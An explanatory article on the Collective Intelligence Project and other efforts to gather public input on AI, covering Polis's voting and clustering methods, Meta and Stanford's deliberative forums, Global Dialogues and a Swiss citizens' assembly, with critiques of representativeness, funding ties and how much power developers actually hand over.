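# The Collective Intelligence Project and other efforts to give the public a say in AI

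## What CIP is and how it is connected to the other efforts

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is an American nonprofit that asks members of the public how artificial intelligence should behave, and tries to get AI developers and governments to use the answers. It belongs to a small field that took shape in 2023, when companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, were writing the rules for their models largely in-house. People in the field use the term "democratic input" for views gathered from the public to inform a decision about AI. Some organisations collect this input themselves, some pay others to collect it, and some supply the software. Almost all of them leave the final decision to the developer or government that asked for the input.

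### The whitepaper and the first assemblies

Divya Siddarth, previously a political economist at Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, previously a research engineer at the AI lab DeepMind, launched CIP in 2023. Jasmine Wang co-wrote the launch announcement with them, but later accounts, such as the 2024 profile in TIME, credit only Siddarth and Huang as founders.

With the launch came a whitepaper on what the Collective Intelligence Project called transformative technologies, meaning advances that are likely to alter society a great deal, as birth control and the internet did. A small number of people and institutions steer such technologies at the start. CIP thought that the camps arguing over how to govern them had all accepted a trade-off between progress (advancing what the technology can do), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). It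 named this the "transformative technology trilemma" and described three ways of failing at it:

- "Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety for progress. Start-ups race ahead, and the public takes part only as consumers and investors.
- "Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation for safety, by trusting a few firms or states with dangerous tools. One of CIP's examples was China's zero-Covid policy, which ended in protests and an abrupt reversal.
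- "Shared stagnation" gives up progress for participation, through local control, restrictive regulation or degrowth, and forgoes things like nuclear power and new medicines.

This diagnosis is about attitudes. CIP did not show that a society can have all three goods in full, and it conceded that some trade-offs will be unavoidable. It objected to people assuming these trade-offs in advance instead of first finding out what the public wants and what the material consequences would be.

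CIP proposed two lines of research. The first was "value elicitation", or better ways to draw out and combine what groups of people want. The second was new kinds of institution, beginning with a "CI corporation" whose investors could earn only a capped return. Value elicitation has become CIP's main work. In *Democracy and AI*, CIP's review of 2025, the leading programmes are Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations across many countries, and Weval, a platform that turns public and expert criteria into tests of AI models. The capped-return company does not appear there. Work on institutions continued as research, for instance in a 2024 paper on how AI companies could democratise their own governance.

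CIP began by running what it called alignment assemblies, in which ordinary people help decide a question about AI, often online. CIP's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* explains that the name covers both the aim, bringing technology into alignment with collective values, and the method, assembling regular people to talk about their needs, hopes and fears. CIP wanted results within months that it could hand directly to AI labs and policymakers. Its *Alignment Assemblies* describes five pilots from 2023. One asked policymakers from the Summit for Democracy about generative AI's effect on democracy. Another, with OpenAI, asked the US public which risks of language models to measure. A third, with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, asked people in Taiwan how government policy should respond to generative AI. A fourth, with Anthropic, asked a sample of Americans what principles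 a model should follow. The fifth asked the Creative Commons community how that foundation should respond to AI training on openly licensed work.

The label covered different kinds of projects. The Summit for Democracy pilot surveyed delegates rather than ordinary members of the public. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) notes that a separate group ran the Creative Commons assembly with CIP's support.

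### The comparable efforts

OpenAI began its own programme in the same spring. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), its nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in setting up a democratic process for asking the public what rules AI systems should follow, within the bounds of the law. OpenAI later reported that nearly 1,000 applicants competed for the grants.

Meta holds Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants learn about a topic and discuss it before giving their views. A forum in October 2023 dealt with generative AI, and another followed a year later. The lab's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* explains that by then the technology had moved beyond chatbots towards agents that carry out more complex tasks. Stanford has since convened a similar forum, the Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum,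 which asks the public about AI agents on behalf of several companies.

The Computational Democracy Project maintains Polis, open-source software in which people write short statements and vote on each other's. Polis then groups people by how they voted. The project began in 2018 as what its *About Us* page calls "a non-profit continuation" of the open-source work. It works with governments, nonprofits, media organisations and universities, which can use Polis to ask any question.

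Public bodies and civil society groups usually commission citizens' assemblies. The members, chosen by lot, learn and deliberate over several days and then write recommendations. Supporters of these assemblies want a global one for AI. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with the British group Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, calls for citizen deliberation to be built into international AI governance. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for an assembly independent of both the leading labs and national governments. Most of CIP's early pilots would not meet that condition.

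### The steps they share

These efforts follow roughly the same steps. Someone sets the question, someone recruits people to answer it, the participants learn and deliberate, an organiser combines their views, and someone decides what to do with the result.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) calls the question the "remit", a prompt that sets the scope of the decision and sometimes the form of the answer. Whoever writes it has already used a good deal of power. For example, asking which risks a developer should measure presupposes that the developer will keep building the model.

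Recruitment matters because volunteers are usually more interested in the subject and surer of their views than other people. The classic remedy is sortition, or choosing participants by lot, usually with an adjustment so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. CIP's early pilots used a cheaper substitute. For the project with Anthropic, a market research company supplied about 1,000 Americans matched to the population on demographic criteria, according to Democracy Technologies, an outlet covering digital participation. The organisers then screened out people with no prior knowledge of AI to avoid off-topic statements, but this also excluded a part of the public that AI will affect as much as any other.

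Deliberation means considering information and other people's arguments before giving a judgement, whereas an ordinary opinion poll records what people already think. The efforts differ most in how they handle deliberation, largely because it is expensive. In its *2024 Annual Report*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) put the price of an in-person Deliberative Poll, Stanford's method of surveying a sample before and after discussion, at $1–2 million, and that of a global assembly at $10 million or more. It said that its first Global Dialogues pilot cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much. CIP acknowledged that the older methods "offer depth", so the saving comes partly from doing less deliberation. Democracy Technologies judged that the 2023 assemblies fell short of the usual standards for citizens' assemblies, citing the online-only format, the screening, the focus on the United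 States and the unclear effect of the results. Siddarth replied that CIP could have spent ten years designing a perfect process but chose to show that something was possible.

Organizers can combine participants' views by counting votes, ranking statements, or having participants draft a text together. The method can change the outcome. For example, a statement with a large majority may still fail if it needs support from every group of voters. The result then goes back to whoever commissioned it, and the value of the process depends on what, if anything, that body promised to do with the result.

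### Ties, money and independence

CIP has taken part in several of the other efforts. It ran pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Andresen (2023) presented the OpenAI partnership to readers of the company's own forum in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*. CIP used Polis for the Anthropic project and to let readers suggest topics for future assemblies. It also has a role in the industry forum run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In the lab's first announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the organisers name Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal as the companies and CIP as adviser. A later announcement, *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*, adds two more companies. CIP describes a somewhat larger role for itself in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, where it says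 it joined Stanford and the companies in convening the public and worked closely with the forum to develop a round of Global Dialogues.

CIP is connected to Taiwan through Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister. In 2023, CIP listed Tang as a member of its alignment assembly team, and Tang's ministry was a pilot partner. In March 2024, the ministry held a nationwide assembly on information integrity, which CIP reports as an extension of its own methodology. Stanford lists a Taiwan Deliberative Poll on the same subject among its *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*. This appears to be the same event, so CIP and Stanford may both be counting one assembly. Tang joined CIP as a senior research fellow in May 2024 and also serves as Taiwan's cyber ambassador at large, according to the Institute of Global Politics at Columbia University.

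In 2023, CIP took no funding from the developers it worked with and kept editorial control of the consultations, according to Democracy Technologies. In March 2024, CIP said it was funded entirely by grant donations and thanked the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network, One Project, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Amaranth Foundation. In its conflict-of-interest statement, CIP still limits its income to philanthropic donations and "currently" rules out money from commercial partnerships or contracts.

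The list of philanthropists has changed, though. CIP's named funders for 2025 were Fast Forward, the Future of Life Institute, Google.org, the Omidyar Network, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Google.org is the charitable arm of Google, which builds the Gemini models, and the 2024 report had already listed it as a supporter. A donation is different from a contract, and CIP's 2023 assurance about OpenAI and Anthropic remains accurate as worded, but it does not mean that no money connected with an AI developer reaches CIP today. CIP's separate list of partners for 2025 includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Microsoft Research, Mozilla and the Stanford lab with its industry forum.

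Staff and access tie CIP to the developers more closely than money does. TIME reported that Huang left in September 2024 to join the Anthropic team that had worked on the joint project. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Saffron Huang* describes her as a research scientist there and an adviser to CIP, while CIP's team page still listed her as a board director in September 2026. The board's interim president works on language models at Google. CIP also needs the labs' cooperation for some of its work. It admitted in its 2024 roadmap that it probably could not have run Anthropic's training method without the people who had developed it. Siddarth has defended working with the companies by arguing that consequential decisions are being made inside them, which is a fair reason. None of these ties is evidence that a developer has shaped a finding, but they do make CIP less independent than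 an outside auditor.

### A scale for power

Consultations are hard to compare, since a large and careful one may have no effect. Ovadya and colleagues propose a way to measure one difference between them, which is how much decision-making power an organisation has passed to a democratic process. Their scale, the Democracy Levels, runs from L0 to L5. They based it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control moves in stages from the driver to the machine. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

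| Level | What the democratic process does | The persuasion rules |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing. The organisation decides alone. | The organisation writes the rules. |
| L1 | Informs. It gives advice when the organisation asks, on a question the organisation chose. | Participants make recommendations; the organisation interprets them and writes the rules. |
| L2 | Specifies. It produces a finished decision, which stands unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance. | Participants write rules that take effect as they are, barring an amendment or veto. |
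| L3 | Binds. The organisation has no veto, provided the decision is feasible and within the remit. | Participants' rules take effect unless a procedure set in advance finds them infeasible. |
| L4 | Starts by itself. A binding process begins whenever an agreed condition arises. | The approach of a new model's deployment, for example, sets off a binding process. |
| L5 | Governs itself. A system of checks and balances decides when and how to use democratic processes. | Democratic bodies also control when the rules come up for revision, and by what method. |

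The step from L1 to L2 matters most for the efforts described above. At L1 the organisation can use whichever parts of the result it likes without explaining why it left out the rest, while at L2 it has to say beforehand on what grounds it may reject them. Ovadya and colleagues place the Anthropic project "arguably" at the step from L0 to L1, and think it could have reached L2 had Anthropic fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles. They also put Meta's Community Forums at L1. These low ratings come partly from insiders, since two of the paper's fourteen authors worked at Meta and one at Remesh, the company that helps CIP run Global Dialogues.

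A high level does not guarantee quality. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, counts as L4 because it regularly makes binding decisions, but it was not designed to represent the public. The authors therefore also assess the process (for instance, whether participants are representative and well informed), the organisation's ability to bind itself, and outsiders' trust. They warn that moving up the scale with a poor process could bind an organisation to a bad decision.

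Some critics would leave all this to governments. Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies are closer to the relevant facts and can act faster than regulators, and that AI crosses borders. This argument is stronger for the upper levels than for L1, where a company can appear to have public consent while keeping all the power it had. They recognise this risk, and hope the scale will expose organisations that claim to be more democratic than they are.

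They do not prescribe a level for every decision. They think the moral case for giving up power is stronger when a decision affects third parties who cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the resources the process takes. The same company could sensibly use L2 for releasing new models and L4 for the rules on how they behave. How much power a company gives up depends on the remit as well as the level, since a binding vote on a trivial question transfers less power than advice that a developer follows on an important one.

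## How Polis and CIP collect written views and votes

Several of CIP's consultations have asked people to write short statements online and vote on what others wrote. The best-known software for this is Polis, which Christopher Small, Colin Megill and colleagues began developing in 2012. According to Participedia, a public database of participation projects, they were responding to communication problems in the Iranian protests of 2009–10 and Occupy Wall Street in 2011. They made Polis open source in 2016, after requests from Taiwan's government. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that now maintains Polis, describes its tools in its *Strategy* as aids for people who facilitate public conversations, such as newsrooms and academics.

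### From votes to opinion groups

An organiser writes a prompt and usually adds some "seed" statements so the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements of under 140 characters, but they cannot reply to anyone. The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* calls this a "wiki survey" because participants supply much of its content.

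The order of the statements is random but weighted. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the formula for a statement's priority:

priority = [A × (1 − P) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

A is the estimated share of voters who agree with the statement, P is the share who pass, and N is the number of votes so far. E is higher for statements that better separate people with different views. The last factor starts at 9 for a new statement, drops to 2 after 15 votes and then approaches 1, so new statements are shown more often. The formula also favors statements that people already like, which makes it harder for an unpopular one to recover from a bad start.

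The votes form a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Few participants vote on every statement, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It also drops people who cast fewer than seven votes. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions along which the rows differ most. This reduces the columns to two dimensions, so that each participant can be plotted as a point.

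Without a correction, people who cast few votes would land near the centre of this map, because averages stand in for their missing votes. The software therefore multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cp), where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on a quarter of the statements ends up twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues call this "somewhat ad hoc" and concede that the weighted order of statements violates the correction's assumptions.

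Finally, the software sorts the points into opinion groups with K-means, an algorithm that gathers points around shared centres. It tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that produces the most compact and best separated groups. For each group, it picks out typical statements, which members are much more likely than other participants to support (or, failing that, to reject). None of these steps depends on the meaning of the words, which is why Polis worked in Traditional Chinese without changes.

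### The score for agreement across groups

Polis offers a score called group-informed consensus, which keeps large groups from outvoting small ones, as they would if Polis ranked statements by total agree votes. For each group, Polis adds 1 to the number of agree votes and 2 to the total number of votes, then divides the first sum by the second. It multiplies the results across groups to get the score. The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes a value of one half and keep a few early votes from counting too much.

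Suppose 100 people fall into groups of 60 and 40, and all of them vote on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 60 | Agree in group of 40 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12 | 72% | 0.30 |
| B | 39 | 26 | 65% | 0.41 |

Statement A scores 61/62 × 13/42, or about 0.30. Statement B scores 40/62 × 27/42, or about 0.41, so it ranks higher even though fewer people agree with it. If everyone in the smaller group had rejected A, its score would have been about 0.02.

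Small groups therefore have something close to a veto over the ranking, but only if the software recognises them as groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. The software forms groups from votes on all the statements together, so other issues could split the 100 people in the example into two groups of 50, each with 36 of A's supporters. A would then score about 0.51, while B would stay near 0.41. The score also shrinks as the number of groups grows. A statement with 80% support in every group scores roughly 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so the score can rank statements within one conversation but is a poor way to compare conversations.

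### Taiwan's use of Polis

Polis had its first large national test in 2015, when Taiwan was deciding whether and how to let Uber operate. Volunteers from the civic technology group g0v, who ran a consultation process called vTaiwan, invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public into one Polis conversation. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Moderation and the seven-vote rule left 98 statements and 1,238 participants.

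Polis found two groups, one for Uber and one against it. Both wanted Uber drivers to carry liability insurance, and both saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport services generally. Small and colleagues note that some topics united or divided people depending on the wording. For example, the groups disagreed about whether Uber was sufficiently regulated but agreed that fair regulation mattered. The developers credit open-ended statements with revealing such subtleties. A more skeptical explanation is that people agree more easily on vaguer statements, although the insurance requirement was specific enough to write into a rule.

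The map used to form the groups also left out most of the variation in votes. Its first dimension captured 22% and its second 6.2%. Some of the rest was probably noise, but people who shared an unusual view that neither dimension captured would not have appeared as a group.

In a transcript from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang credited the vTaiwan process with half a dozen laws and regulations, including the one on Uber. Polis was only one stage. Face-to-face talks followed the online votes, so the Uber case is evidence for using the two together.

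The 2023 assembly with CIP used the same pattern for generative AI. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) announced the partnership on 25 May. CIP lists copyright, compensation, bias, public services and wider social effects among the topics. *Democratizing AI*, a Taiwanese account, reports that the pilot took place at the Ideathon, a hackathon for ideas, and describes an upgrade to a new version of Polis. In-person workshops followed on 26 August and 2 September. CIP expected the results to shape the Ideathon directly and enter government policy over the next year. The ministry hoped they would inform the AI Basic Act, which the cabinet was then drafting.

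### The risk survey with OpenAI

For its survey with OpenAI in June 2023, CIP used All Our Ideas, a different wiki survey. Participants see two statements side by side and choose one, and the software ranks all the statements by their wins and losses. This method suits questions about priorities better than Polis, where a participant can agree with every statement. But it produces a single ranking for the whole sample, so a statement can rank high even if a minority is united against it.

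The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) describes the procedure. CIP recruited 1,000 Americans, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region, and gave them two weeks. The prompt was an unfinished sentence about what each person wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". Participants wrote their own endings or voted on other people's. The pool held 136 statements, 92 from CIP and 44 from participants. Participants wrote all five of the top statements:

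| Participants wanted to make sure that… | Score |
|---|---|
| people fully understand what these systems are and do not rely on them too much | 67 |
| there is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful answers | 64 |
| AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |

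That is a good reason to let people add statements, since a fixed questionnaire of CIP's own items would have missed all five. The ranking is harder to interpret. Almost anyone would choose "help (not hurt) people" over a narrower worry, so a developer learns little from that choice. The top statement combines two concerns, understanding and overreliance, and the votes do not measure support for each one separately.

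CIP also concluded that people reject a "Wild West" for AI, because a call to scrap regulation ranked last of 136 statements. But participants were completing a sentence about how to make AI safe, and a call to remove safeguards hardly fits that sentence. CIP's moderators also removed statements they could not act on, such as one participant's view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. The survey could therefore rank worries about AI development but could not measure how many people wanted it to stop.

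CIP designed the exercise to choose topics for evaluations (tests of AI models). But when it sorted the statements into 15 categories, the top three were about oversight, public understanding and governance, ahead of every specific risk. CIP therefore widened its recommendations, asking companies not only to test for overreliance but also to monitor the effects of models after release, share data on how people use them and show that they enforce their usage policies.

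OpenAI attended a roundtable and responded to the report, as it had promised. It agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, but its response mostly listed work already under way and included no new test or deadline. This was L1 in the Democracy Levels, since the public advised OpenAI and OpenAI kept the power to decide.

### Global Dialogues

Global Dialogues, CIP's multi-country consultations, became a regular programme in February 2025. CIP says it recruits by stratified sampling, dividing a population into categories and drawing people from each. AI tools translate the discussion and help facilitate it. CIP then combines the answers partly by "bridging", which favours views supported by people who otherwise disagree, the same idea as Polis's consensus score. CIP wants to record both majority views and minority concerns after participants have encountered trade-offs and opposing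 arguments.

In 2025 it ran six rounds with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. Across the rounds it found widespread concern about fairness and misinformation, and strong support for transparency, explanations and some form of recourse. Its review of the year gives several figures in summary form, without the questions as participants saw them:

- 28% thought that AI should overrule existing rules or authorities when its calculations point to a better result.
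- 58% thought that AI could decide things for them better than their local politicians do.
- 13.7% said that someone they knew had had deeply concerning or "reality-distorting" interactions with AI.

The first two figures can both be true because the questions used different verbs. The 58% were judging what AI *could* do, which may reflect their opinion of local politicians more than any wish to hand over power. When results are this sensitive to wording, the exact questions matter as much as the percentages. The third figure doesn't measure how common such episodes are, since many people may know the same person.

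CIP calls Global Dialogues the world's most representative signal of what people want from AI. Its rounds in 2025 averaged roughly 1,700 people. Spread evenly over 70 countries, that would be about two dozen people in each, far too few to describe opinion in any one country. The programme is better suited to finding patterns that recur across regions. CIP plans to add panels that follow the same people over time, which would help separate real changes in opinion from changes in who took part.

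### Who counts as the public

People in a sample that matches the census on age or income can still differ from the public in other ways. Those who sign up for online studies have internet access and spare time, and are willing to answer questions for money. For the OpenAI survey, CIP also told prospective participants that the researchers wanted to build AI in line with the public's values, which may have put off people who distrust such efforts.

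In *Who is the public?* (2026), the researcher Jessica Dai describes a workshop she held on public feedback for AI. She distinguishes between users of AI products, people whom researchers recruit for studies or polls, and anyone who chooses to report an experience. These groups have different concerns. One speaker at the workshop showed polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A developer that consults its own customers can therefore expect more favorable answers. OpenAI also sent the 2023 poll to some ChatGPT users, whose answers are useful for learning about customers but can't replace those of the matched sample.

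Dai also questions who takes part for the usual pay. Academic studies typically offer up to $10 an hour, often through the recruitment platform Prolific, which CIP lists as a partner. That is below the minimum wage in 30 US states but can be significant money elsewhere, and participants in the workshop were unsure how this affects who signs up. Dai still thinks polls can show the general mood if results are read to only one significant figure, which would make CIP's 13.7% about one in ten.

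Random invitations reduce self-selection but do not eliminate it. For Taiwan's follow-up assembly in 2024, the organisers texted 200,000 randomly generated mobile numbers, according to Participedia. They got 1,760 valid responses, under 1%, and 447 people took part. Unlike with a volunteer panel, anyone with a mobile phone had a chance of being invited, but people still chose whether to reply.

*Recursive Public*, a vTaiwan project with OpenAI funding, used open recruitment and drew over 1,000 people as participants and contacts spread the word. Of its 389 statements, 307 reached at least 70% agreement. This may reflect real common ground, or a network of people who already thought alike. The Computational Democracy Project does not consider open recruitment a defect in itself, because it wants the widest possible set of "engaged citizens" to set the agenda. That aim is reasonable, but the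 votes of openly recruited participants are weak evidence of what a population thinks.

### Consensus without conversation

A vote doesn't record a person's reasons or how much they care. The Polis developers planned to let people mark a statement as important. They acknowledge other distortions: early statements collect more votes, early participants miss later statements unless they return, and moderators can introduce bias. Megill has defended the ban on replies by arguing that most people on social media read without writing, so a design built around clicking can include nearly everyone. He has also argued that without replies, the data form a matrix that machines can analyse.

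Connor (2026), an anthropologist at Leiden University, objects in *Computing consensus* to the idea of democracy behind this design. She argues that the developers have redefined consensus, from something people create by arguing with each other to a pattern that already exists in their opinions and only needs an algorithm to find it. Political conflict then looks like noise in the data. Her study began with a Dutch civic association that stopped using Polis after one trial, partly over data protection. Its leader saw no substantive connection between the statements Polis presented as consensus.

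Connor describes consensus statements as those with the most agree votes in each group, which differs slightly from the formula that Small and colleagues published. She objects that two groups can support the same statement for incompatible reasons, which votes don't reveal. This objection also applies to the published formula.

Connor's main evidence comes from *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), in which the Polis team and Anthropic tried Claude on data from a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. When asked for new statements likely to win consensus, Claude wrote that everyone wants "a safe, supportive, and thriving community" and that compromise can go a long way. The residents' own most popular statements were about traffic on a named road, the price of cable television, and the need for officials to abstain from voting on projects in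 which they have a stake. Connor fears that machine-written statements could produce an "illusion" of consensus, too vague for anyone to act on.

The comparison is striking, but it covers only six statements, which an early model wrote from its own summary and no resident voted on. The team opposed replacing human participants and reported that limits on how much text the model could take in reduced the quality of the results. The residents' statements are also good evidence for ordinary Polis, because people who could not reply to each other still agreed, by 509 votes to 23, on a pointed demand about conflicts of interest.

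The developers have only partly answered the wider objection. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* accepts that it is reasonable to ask whether Polis is for surveying a population or for developing consensus, particularly since participants may see results while they are still voting, but it leaves the question open. Organisers usually pass the results on to a discussion among citizens, stakeholders or officials, and where this happens it is the best reply to Connor. vTaiwan held such discussions before the Uber rules. In CIP's survey with OpenAI, six of the 1,000 participants joined the roundtable, and CIP chose them from the first few volunteers.

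## How Meta's forums and citizens' assemblies deliberate

A Deliberative Poll counts final answers only from people who took part in the discussion. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this method for its October 2023 forum with Meta, which asked participants what principles should guide how generative AI engages with users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how the forum worked in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, which Meta chose.

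### A Deliberative Poll, step by step

1. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 16,000 members of its online panels and asked whether they would join a weekend of online discussion. About 5,500 were interested.
2. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, who would answer the survey twice without any briefing or discussion.
3. Participants received background material on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against. An advisory committee had checked the material.
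4. They met by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken and moved the group through the agenda.
5. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a plenary session.
6. Participants and the control group took the survey again. The final count was 1,545 participants and 1,108 people in the control group.

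Opinions can change over a few weeks for reasons other than the forum, such as news about AI, so the lab subtracts the control group's change from the participants' change. For example, participants rated a proposal to let chatbots use a person's emotional cues to offer support, provided the person knows. German participants' average rating rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the control group's fell, so the estimated effect of the forum was 0.62. Brazilian participants' average rating rose by 0.48, which was statistically significant by itself but not in comparison with the control group.

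This comparison is weaker than a clean experiment. Only 39% of the people invited to the weekend took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People who give up a weekend may be more open to changing their minds than people who only fill in a survey. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the forum began, although most of the differences were small.

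About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. That suggests the invitation appealed most to people interested in AI. The lab calls the participants highly representative and weights the results by age, gender and education, but this weighting would not correct for interest in AI.

### How opinions moved in Meta's forums

The largest shifts on the proposals were about 16 percentage points:

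| View | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed to chatbots using past conversations without telling the user | US | 36% | 52% |
| In favour of human-like chatbots | Spain | 38% | 54% |
| In favour of human-like chatbots if the user knows | Spain | 46% | 62% |
| In favour of keeping a chatbot with an entertaining personality to that role | US | 43% | 58% |
| In favour of a chatbot saying that it is a bot in every response | Spain | 22% | 6% |

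Some of this change came from undecided people forming an opinion. On the entertaining chatbots, the share of Americans who answered "don't know" fell by almost 11 points, which could account for most of the rise in support. In Spain, opposition to human-like chatbots fell by 8 points, so some people there probably changed sides. Germans moved slightly against the same proposal.

Majorities of participants in all four countries accepted human-like chatbots if the user is informed, and larger majorities (from 64% in Brazil to 79% in Germany) opposed them if the user is not. But support for disclosure in every response fell in all four countries, and a single notice at registration became the most popular option. Pollsters who asked only whether chatbots should identify themselves would not have found this shift.

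Other answers are hard to turn into a rule because a developer could cite them to support conflicting policies. After deliberating, 78% of Brazilian participants wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship and avoid romance, but 64% also thought users should be able to interact with chatbots in any legal way they like.

Participants also learned about AI, though less than the phrase "informed opinion" might suggest. The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose from 40% to 60%. At the end, only 24% of American participants and 21% of Spanish participants correctly answered a question about what data language models are trained on.

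The October 2024 forum asked how AI agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact. Meta counts 887 participants in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, and another 1,033 people were in the control group. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which published its analysis in April 2025, treats the event as five separate deliberations because it recruited each country's sample independently. Each country averaged about 177 participants, so the 2024 forum could not detect shifts in opinion as small as the 2023 forum could. The summary lists the trade-offs participants considered, including consent, transparency and human-like behaviour, but gives no figures for how opinions changed.

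Meta says it takes the findings to teams across the company to inform products and policies. In its overview of the forums, it gives the example of "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public spaces in its virtual-reality platform Horizon. That tool came from an earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse, not from either forum on generative AI. Meta says implementation can take time and promises to publish updates. It did not commit in advance to adopting any result.

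### Two consultations on AI agents

In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab extended the method to a group of six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Its Industry-Wide Forum brought together 503 people from India and the United States to discuss AI agents. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, CIP was among the outside groups that vetted the briefing materials for balance and accuracy.

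Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent finalises an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking about it rather than guessing from their language or location.

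The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) put similar questions to more than 1,000 people in the sixth round of Global Dialogues. CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes settings, even if that makes them slower. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a human to step in when the AI makes an error. Three-quarters of respondents thought automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes were very important.

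The two exercises agree on the main point, that people will delegate more if they can approve an action first or undo it afterwards. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same ideas about what matters probably shaped both sets of questions. CIP developed its round with the forum, passed the findings on to the forum and checked the forum's briefing materials.

The forum found that people became more willing to accept risky uses of AI as they discussed safeguards, but it covered only two countries. CIP's round covered more of the world and found that trust varied by region. In Asia, about a third of participants generally trusted AI companies and fewer trusted government, while in Europe more trusted government than AI companies. Most people in CIP's round also said that the builders of AI should be accountable, rather than its users or regulators. That answer is awkward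 for the forum's sponsors, and it is not among the findings that Stanford and Meta highlight.

In their published reactions, the companies made no specific commitments. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results showed how important the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards was. The lab planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

### Assemblies that write their own recommendations

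Participants in a Deliberative Poll choose among proposals written by others. Members of a citizens' assembly usually start with a broad question and write the answer themselves. This process takes more time and limits how many people can take part.

In November 2025, the AI Center at EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, worked with the University of Geneva to organise a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. The center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to give up four days, and a weighted lottery picked 40 of them. The weights partly corrected for the volunteers being unrepresentative. For example, 49% of the volunteers had a university degree, compared with 38% of the members.

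The members spent the first day learning about AI and setting rules for their discussions. On the second day, they questioned experts and sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the third, they narrowed these to five issues. On the last day, they drafted proposals, voted on trade-offs and edited the wording together on a large screen. The organisers published the French text as the members had approved it.

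The 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit compliance with ethical standards, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The members also asked for more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people keep meeting in person. A company would be unlikely to include that last idea in a list of options for chatbot design. The members made work one of their five issues, although preventing unemployment and supporting workers made up only 9% of the choices for Swiss AI policy in the earlier questionnaire. The assembly had only 40 members, so a different draw could have produced a different list.

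The organiser, EPFL, had interests of its own. One of its professors gave the introductory talk and spoke again at the second day's hearings, and one proposal was for lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL among the recipients. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they did not feel steered, but they may not have realised what other experts would have told them. They also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, as did participants in all four countries of Meta's 2023 forum, so a company's sponsorship is not needed to explain such a shift. People may come to view AI more favourably as they learn about it, or organisers who work on AI may present it favourably.

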